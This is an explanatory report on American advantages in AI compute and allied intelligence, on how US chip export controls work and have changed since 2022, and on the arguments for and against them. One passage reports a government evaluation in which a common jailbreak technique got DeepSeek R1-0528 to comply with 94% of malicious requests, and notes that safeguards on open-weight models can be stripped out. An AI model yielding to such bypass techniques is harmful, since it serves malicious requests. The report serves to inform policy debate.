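# American advantages in AI, computing power and allied intelligence, and how far chip export controls constrain rival states

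## What the US advantages are and how chip export controls work

The United States is home to most of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the world's AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for these models, also go to the United States. *AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States also shares military intelligence with a group of close allies, and China and Russia have no real equivalent to this network.

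Since October 2022 the US government has tried to protect America's lead in computing power by restricting what American companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to China, Russia and other rivals. It uses export controls, which are rules that require a government licence before a listed good or technology goes to a given country, company or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. People disagree about whether the American advantages will last, and about whether the controls preserve them or weaken them by pushing China to build its own industry. Much of that disagreement depends on what a chip does and exactly what a rule covers.

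### Intelligence and allies

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military term for watching an adversary. Satellites photograph bases, drones film roads and harbours, and antennas pick up radio and radar signals. The military then has to process the recordings, work out what they show and tell commanders while the information is still useful. AI helps mostly with processing and interpretation, where software can pick out vehicles in thousands of images faster than analysts can.

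Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. The two countries signed an agreement on signals intelligence in 1946, and the other three joined over the following decade. The same five countries run joint bodies for defence research and common military standards. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) singles out their research body, the Technical Cooperation Program, as a good place for AI experiments because the five trust one another enough to exchange sensitive data.

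NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is much larger and looser. It is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America, founded in 1949, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. It works by consensus, which is slow, so smaller groups of members often cooperate outside it. According to Stanley-Lockman, its particular strength is standardisation. NATO agreements set common formats for imagery, data storage and data links so that one country's systems can read another's data. Members find it easier to agree on these standards than to put them into practice at home.

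The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy called this network of allies an "asymmetric strategic advantage that no competitor or rival can match". Stanley-Lockman agrees, arguing that the United States fights in coalitions while China and Russia often act alone. The network's practical value depends on interoperability (whether different countries' forces and systems can exchange data and act on it together) and releasability (which allies the rules allow to see a given piece of intelligence). Interoperability was already under strain in 2021, because the allies were spending less than the Pentagon on digital equipment and the gap in capabilities was growing.

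### What an AI chip does

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters. A program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output misses the target and adjusts the parameters slightly, then repeats this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters without changing them to answer a question or carry out a task.

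Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because their thousands of small cores perform the same step at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the leading designer, turned a product for computer games into one for AI. The big change came in 2017, when Nvidia added cores built only for this arithmetic. Each could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps, in one tick of the chip's clock.

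An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. Epoch AI describes the parts in a comparison of Nvidia with its Chinese competitor Huawei. The logic die does the computing. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, holds the data and feeds it to the logic die. Both rest on an interposer, usually another slice of silicon, which links them through thousands of very fine wires. Joining the pieces, called packaging, has become a hard industrial problem in its own right. Manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several into one package. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM.

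A chip's memory deserves as much attention as its processor. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token (a word or a piece of one). Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, it can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. The later H200 has the same processor but faster memory, which reads 4,800 gigabytes a second and raises the limit to about 69 tokens a second.

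*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, offers a rule of thumb that processing speed usually limits training a model, and memory speed usually limits running it. The gap between the two speeds is widening. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth has taken more than three years to double.

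Developers have increased the computing power used for training by buying more chips as well as better ones. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for 40% of the growth, better chips for about 27%, and longer training runs for the rest. A country with weaker chips can therefore make up some of the difference by using more of them, if it can get enough.

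### Who designs, makes and equips

No country makes an AI chip by itself. American companies design most of them. Nvidia and AMD design chips to sell to others, while Google and Amazon design them largely for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Its Chinese counterpart, SMIC, uses older methods. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the Chinese company CXMT is trying to catch up.

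The Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment that chip factories use. The United States is therefore strong in chip design and factory machinery but weaker in manufacturing, which makes it vulnerable if anything happens to Taiwan. Washington still has leverage because hardly any advanced chip factory in the world runs without American machines.

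Software is a less visible part of the lead. Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools that AI developers have used for well over a decade, works better and has more users than its rivals' equivalents. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that by 2025 AMD's best chip had overtaken Nvidia's in 16-bit arithmetic and was 1.12 times as fast. They did not expect this to weaken Nvidia's position much, and they attributed that position in good part to CUDA.

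### Counting computing power

Because some chips are many times faster than others, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's theoretical peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

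The H100e unit leaves out much of what determines a chip's usefulness. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e because the two chips have the same logic die, even though the H200 is clearly better for running models. The unit also excludes how quickly chips exchange data and how much of their theoretical speed the software uses. Epoch AI thinks this last omission makes the figure overstate Huawei's computing power, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

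American export rules use a different yardstick, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each step counts as two operations, then multiplies by the bit length, which is the size of the input numbers. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already equals 2 × MacTOPS, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, it performs half as many operations, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

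The two units agree closely for older chips but not for the newest. Nvidia's B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and Epoch AI puts its peak speed at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times the H100's. By IFP's figures, the B300 is about a third as fast with 8-bit numbers, which makes it only about 2.3 H100e. Which ratio is fairer depends on whether developers use 4-bit arithmetic, and at the end of 2025 IFP knew of no frontier company that trained large models in a way that benefited from it. The choice also affects comparisons between countries, because Epoch AI's study of Huawei derives its H100-equivalents from TPP and so gives Nvidia's latest chips the higher value.

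### The legal tools

Under a licence requirement, a company can ship a controlled good only if BIS approves its application. Its chances depend on the review policy for that good and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS nearly always refuses. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits, and under a presumption of approval, it normally grants the licence. The government can loosen or tighten a control a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

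The licence requirement also applies after a good is first sold. It covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A Malaysian firm that resells a server full of H100s to a buyer in China needs an American licence, just as Nvidia would. Reselling without a required licence is called diversion, and it is the most common form of chip smuggling.

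For AI chips the central provision is an entry in the US control list with the number 3A090. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has three parts:

| Part of the entry | What it catches |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92 |
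| 3A090.b | Chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | HBM that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package |

Performance density is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. It is roughly 19 for an H100, which has a die of about 814 square millimetres. The rules limit density because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small, efficient chips, each just below the TPP limit. To get under the density limit as well, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

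Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, shows how closely companies design chips to these thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. This puts the H20's TPP at about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold. With a die the size of the H100's, its performance density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 threshold. Its memory is faster than the H100's, but none of the tests for processors measures memory.

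Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from the processor tests unless their TPP reaches 4,800, so most gaming cards are exempt. The HBM test covers only memory sold separately, because the processor tests already cover memory inside a finished AI chip. In practice, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, exporters can generally still ship the old HBM2 standard without a licence, but they need one for HBM2e and everything newer.

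Other controls depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people who may not receive goods under US jurisdiction without a licence, often including goods that are not on the control list. The government added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Licensing for advanced chips also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a data centre in Singapore whose ultimate parent is based in China is treated much like one in China.

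Export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America, since the chips are made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends them to foreign goods made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology. If such a good also meets the performance tests and is going to a restricted destination or buyer, the seller needs a licence from Washington, even when the good never enters the United States. So even if a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip entirely by itself, TSMC may not be allowed to make it.

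A manufacturer may not know what a chip is for, and a dishonest customer can lie about it, so BIS reversed the burden of proof in January 2025. A manufacturer must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometre process or better (roughly, anything from the past decade's advanced production lines) is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the specifications. Otherwise, the manufacturer or an approved packaging company must attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without HBM.

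The last group of controls is meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. BIS requires a licence to export listed chipmaking machines, and to export other goods when the exporter knows they will help a Chinese plant make advanced chips. Americans also need a licence to support such a plant with their work. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan have introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines. The HBM limits serve the same purpose, because a Chinese company with good logic dies but no fast memory cannot finish a competitive AI chip.

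### The rules since 2022

The United States developed the current chip export controls in steps, several of which responded to how companies had adapted to the previous one.

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. The aim, as restated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, including its use of AI to design weapons. BIS did not publish a draft first, and it later argued that a delay of six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. A chip needed a licence only if it had a TPP of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, nearly identical to its best chips but with slower links.

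- October 2023: BIS drops the link-speed condition, which had made the A800 and H800 possible, and brings in performance density. It extends the chip controls to many more countries, largely in the Middle East and Central Asia, and to companies with headquarters in restricted countries wherever they operate. Nvidia designs the H20 to fit the new limits.

- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and further types of chipmaking machine to the controls, and puts 140 more names on the Entity List, most of them Chinese.

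- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for close allies, limits on quantity for most other countries and a near-ban for China and Russia. It would also have controlled, for the first time, the parameters of the most advanced models that companies keep private. Industry and several partner governments objected. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed on the books for another eighteen months, and as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, recounts, companies could not be sure which parts of it still counted.

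- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip passes the published tests. The order also covers other chips with similar memory or link speeds, so it reaches the quality that TPP misses.

- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, subject to conditions. On paper this restores the gap of 2022. The best chip the United States may sell to China again has a TPP 3.54 times lower than the best it keeps, where the rules of early 2025 had made it 23.6 times. That comparison concerns single chips and takes no account of how many licences officials grant.

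- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to remote access, the renting of chips in foreign data centres over the internet, and requires licences for chip sales to five more countries with a high risk of diversion. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept one piece that matters, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

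Since September 2026, US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change comes from an executive order, according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an ordinary AI chip. The new term does not refer to superintelligence in the older sense of a machine far more capable than any human.

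## The case for denying rivals advanced chips

Supporters of strict controls want China to get as little advanced computing power as possible, and many of them opposed the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 there. They include analysts at several Washington think tanks, the AI company Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and members of Congress from both parties. They differ on details, but most of them share an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

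1. Frontier AI will soon decide which states hold military and economic power. (A forecast.)
2. Developing and running frontier AI takes vast computing power. (Empirical.)
3. The United States and its allies hold the chokepoints in the supply of that computing power. (Empirical.)
4. China and other rivals cannot build substitutes soon. (Empirical, but partly a forecast.)
5. Denying them chips and chipmaking machines therefore preserves the American lead. (The conclusion, which also assumes that governments can enforce the controls.)

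The case for denying rivals advanced chips rests on a value judgement that the world will be safer if democracies lead in AI than if the Chinese Communist Party does. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei adds that the aim is to prevent China from gaining military dominance, and that it should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine.

### From chips to power

An early statement of the case is *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners. In his essay from the same month, Amodei writes that if China can get millions of chips, both countries will have such systems. He doubts that this balance would last, because China could put more of its talent and money into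 military uses and has a huge industrial base. If China can't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have the systems, at least for a while, and that lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, gives more concrete examples. The Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing would have had first use of it.

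These examples show that frontier models are useful to a military, but not that they decide the balance of power. In partial support of that stronger claim, Anthropic asserts that a state can field a new capability within weeks. This matters because a lead of several months is worth little if armies need years to absorb a new model. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

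The premise about computing power has firmer support. Developers have found that models improve fairly smoothly as they spend more on training. In Amodei's illustration, which uses invented round numbers, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

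More efficient methods have not reduced the demand for chips. Amodei observes that when a new technique halves the cost of a given result, companies spend the savings on a more capable model. Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to such techniques. A country with more chips can run more copies of its models and let each one work longer on a problem. IFP expects this advantage to matter more as AI takes over parts of AI research.

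Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and its allies dominate chip design, advanced manufacturing and chipmaking machines. McGuire goes further, arguing that computing power is the only real American edge because China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Washington can also restrict computing power by blocking chip shipments, whereas it cannot stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

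McGuire argues that Huawei, which makes substitutes for Nvidia's chips, is falling further behind Nvidia and will produce only a few per cent as much computing power. The main reason is that SMIC cannot buy the machines it needs to move beyond 7-nanometre chips, a generation Nvidia last used in 2020. High-bandwidth memory is a second bottleneck. If this is right, the controls on chipmaking machines help keep the controls on chips effective by limiting the supply of substitutes.

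### How much denial is enough

Supporters disagree about what success would look like. McGuire treats a country's total output of computing power as the best single measure of its strength in AI hardware. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that national totals are the wrong test, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to match the Americans and its government can order chips to be concentrated there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Harithas estimates that China could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

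On this account, the controls do little until a single model needs millions of chips, which Harithas says experts consider possible by 2030. GPT-4 needed about 25,000. Once a model needs millions, China can no longer get by on a mix of smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei products. The controls are meant to make entering the field hard enough that these sources no longer suffice, which doesn't require a perfect embargo.

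Denial therefore depends on AI continuing to need ever more chips of the same kind. Harithas lists several ways China could make denial fail, including algorithms that need far less computing, training spread across several data centres, and new methods of printing circuits. Similarly, China became the leading producer of electric cars without mastering the petrol engine. The American government might also learn of a Chinese breakthrough in AI or chipmaking a year or two late, since Beijing would have good reason to hide it.

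A separate dispute concerns which chips to deny. President Trump has said that the United States will keep the most advanced ones for itself, which leaves room to sell older or weaker models. IFP thinks performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a Chinese company using B30As, which have half the B300's performance at about half the price, would pay only about 20% more than an American one for an equally powerful training cluster. With H200s, IFP later calculated, the Chinese company would pay about 50% more, though Beijing would probably cover some of the extra cost.

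Trump blocked sales of the B30A to China but then allowed sales of the H200. By IFP's reasoning, allowing the H200 gave up much of what blocking the B30A had protected. Sales to China could also leave American customers with fewer chips, because the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips compete for the same memory, factory lines and packaging.

### A lead as time for safety

People who care little about military rivalry can accept another argument for a wide lead. AI safety researchers have long worried about races in which each developer skips precautions for fear of losing. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, in February 2025 that this worry and support for export controls "aren't really opposed", although supporting the controls can look like joining a race. Amodei's concern is a race between evenly matched countries.

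A developer that is two months ahead loses its lead if it spends three months on extra testing, while one that is eighteen months ahead can do the testing, or be required to by its government, and still be ahead. Anthropic believes that tighter controls and action against copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States is well ahead.

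Anthropic adds that who leads matters because Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can strip out its safeguards.

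A lead makes caution possible, but someone still has to choose it, and an American company that is far ahead of China may be barely ahead of another American company. The safety argument is also in tension with Amodei's argument about power, in which the leader uses its head start to build better AI with AI and so extends its lead. The leader cannot use the same month both to do that and to go more slowly, although a two-year lead would leave time for some of each.

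### Replies to critics

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. Amodei disputes some observers' conclusion that this showed the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million on the training run for V3, the model on which it built R1. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven to ten months older and, in Amodei's view, still better. He guesses that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, so a cheaper and somewhat weaker model was roughly in line with that trend.

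DeepSeek was not especially short of chips. It reportedly had about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei estimated that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. Many of DeepSeek's chips were H20s or H800s, which Nvidia had probably sold legally. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what a severe shortage would do.

Anthropic says later Chinese models have also stayed close because of talented researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. McGuire notes that DeepSeek still named computing power as its biggest constraint in December 2025. These points are reasonable, but they could make the case impossible to disprove, since supporters could credit the controls for a wide gap and blame loopholes for a narrow one. Amodei did make a testable prediction,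 that the crowding at the frontier would end quickly as training became more expensive. Sixteen months later, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", which is not clearly longer than the seven to ten months in Amodei's essay.

Critics also object that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already building one, since it launched Made in China 2025 and its national chip fund years before the controls. IFP argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it has, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Chinese ones. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei buyers, and in 2025 Chinese regulators barred companies from buying Nvidia's H20. IFP's argument holds until Chinese factories can produce in volume. After that, Huawei's sales will be limited by demand, and Nvidia's absence from the market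 will start to help it.

Supporters of the controls disagree most about the objection that chips can be smuggled. Amodei argues that the controls never aimed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips, and that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion or to move a million chips. In its 2026 scenarios with poor enforcement, however, IFP assumes that China smuggles in 4% of American chip output, or about 275,000 B300s. That would cut the American advantage in new computing power by more than 60%. If the 4% figure is even roughly right, the case for the controls depends on enforcement as much as on any of its premises. Clark (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a House committee, likewise said that the value of the controls depends on closing loopholes.

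### Demands and pending bills

Supporters want the government to lower the limit on what China may buy, track chips after their sale, block remote access and tighten the controls on machines. By early December 2026 Congress was close to doing all four through the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes the final House text, published on 8 December.

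Amodei wanted to ban even the H20, and McGuire argued against selling the H200. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress, would set a higher limit. It would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. The ban itself would apparently not cover the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation.

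The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips so that diversion is discovered sooner. The defence bill would also oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. BIS had already written such a rule in November, but a later administration would find a statutory duty harder to drop than a regulation.

The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines to China. China cannot buy the most advanced machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet light, but it can still buy some of the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes. IFP wants to bar all sales of the immersion machines to China, and Anthropic would also restrict their servicing. Since the main supplier is Dutch, Washington needs either its allies' consent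 or a way to compel them. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the act, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China.

Members of both parties support these measures. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that three Democratic senators, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, publicly pressed Trump in September over his dealings with Xi Jinping. The administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 endorsed denying adversaries advanced computing power. Yet that year the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act,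 from the defence bill.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change of fortune largely to a scandal. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped smuggle chips to China. In early December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. Shortly before that hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the three acts for inclusion in the bill. As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted on the final text, and the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

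## The case against the controls

Opponents of the chip controls object to them for different reasons. Nvidia and several officials in the Trump administration want China to keep buying American chips so that it stays dependent on them. Some scholars argue that the controls push China to make technology it used to import, so Washington gains a few years and then loses its leverage. The Chinese government calls the controls an abuse of national security. Some people who worry about AI safety object to the idea of a race with China, though many of them do not want Nvidia to sell more chips.

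### Keeping China on American technology

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written testimony for the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive argued that America does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The argument is that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips write their programs with its CUDA tools, which makes moving to Huawei harder each year and deprives Huawei of their orders and bug reports. On this view, a ban forces them to switch, after which they have less reason to come back and Huawei has a tested product to sell in other countries.

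Chinese analyst Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, similarly says in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Nvidia's software advantage will weaken once Chinese customers can run their models reliably on other suppliers' chips.

Huang has argued against the controls for years, and Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in that argument. On a 2025 earnings call, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was in effect closed to American companies and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was blunter on CNBC in July 2025, saying Washington wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology,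 while keeping the best chips at home.

The administration had a further reason for allowing the H200. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) quoted press reports that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to perform as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The officials also reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If so, withholding the H200 would deny China little and send customers to Huawei. But Huawei's system uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, so Huawei can build far fewer systems from a given number of chips.

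It is also unclear how good a chip the United States would have to sell to keep Chinese customers. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best, which is meant to make it safe to sell. But in Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, Huang says that America can't degrade the chips it offers China because "they won't accept that", and should sell the most competitive ones it can. Customers will keep buying an American chip only while it is clearly better than Huawei's. As Huawei improves, Washington would have to keep raising the limit on chip performance, and each increase would give China more of the computing power that the controls' supporters want to deny it.

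Critics also argue that Chinese sales pay for American research. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, replies that the companies are already among the most profitable in the world and that investors are eager to give them more money. Nvidia's recent results support Cass. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had risen 103%, and that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China. The funding argument is stronger for American makers of chipmaking machines, which in some recent years have earned a third or more of their revenue in China.

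### Whether the buyers would stay dependent

The dependence argument holds only if Chinese buyers keep relying on American chips, and Beijing has tried to prevent that. Its regulators discouraged and then barred purchases of the H20 in 2025. The National (2025) cited media reports that China had blocked imports while it investigated alleged backdoors, which Nvidia denied. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump who supported the sales, told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was apparently rejecting American chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

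Because the Chinese government controls imports, it can let in Nvidia's chips while Huawei is short of capacity, then shut them out once Chinese factories catch up. American sales would then relieve China's shortage without taking customers Huawei could have served.

Supporters of sales can answer that Beijing's limits are hard to sustain, because Chinese developers forced onto worse hardware fall behind their American competitors and press for exceptions. The H20 was also a deliberately weakened chip, and according to Huang, a better one would meet less resistance. Nvidia's H200 shipments to China in 2026 give this reply some support. But a government rationing imports would also have let those chips in, so the shipments don't show whether Beijing would tolerate lasting dependence.

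Another problem is that, to preserve China's dependence on Nvidia, the United States would have to sell China the means to compete at the frontier of AI. Chen says Chinese chips can already do many of the tasks involved in running a trained model. But training the next generation of flagship models requires thousands of chips to work together reliably for months, Chen says, and changing suppliers at that scale is hard. China therefore depends on Nvidia most for training frontier models.

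Huang's claims about China are also hard to reconcile. In 2026 Fox Business ran the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If that is true, new sales will create little dependence. Huang could reply that the restrictions caused this, but then it may be too late to reverse it. Cass similarly complains that the industry sometimes assumes American technology can become permanently entrenched, and at other times that China is catching up so fast that American companies may as well profit while they can.

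### Nvidia after November 2026

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over as interim chief executive, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). On 17 November Kress said the company had stopped shipping H200s and other Hopper data-centre chips to China, although it had licences for them. The same day the board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia's interim CEO Colette Kress takes on export compliance* that the compliance teams would answer directly to Kress and the new committee. Nvidia had no chief compliance officer at the time.

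The board brought Huang back eleven days after the resignation, at Trump's urging. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would create the post of chief compliance officer and apply the government's new remote-access rule worldwide. It said it trusted Congress, working with the administration, to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern", and how many. It also backed legislation to give the rule a firmer legal basis. Foreign companies that rent out Nvidia's chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify where their chips are. The tool covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold.

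Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, called the new measures a pivot for Huang, which is a fair description of his change of position on smuggling. Huang had once been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

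Huang's view on sales has changed much less. In remarks prepared for House members that week, he accepted that national security must set some boundaries but repeated that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. The written statement to the Senate promised that Nvidia would "comply fully" with whatever the government decides, but did not mention the H200 or whether shipments would resume.

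### Controls as a spur to Chinese industry

Huang's warning about a ban draws on an argument that scholars with no stake in Nvidia's sales also make. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described how a state that controls the hubs of a global network can cut off its rivals, and how this gives the rivals a reason to build alternatives. On this view, a government weakens a chokepoint each time it uses it.

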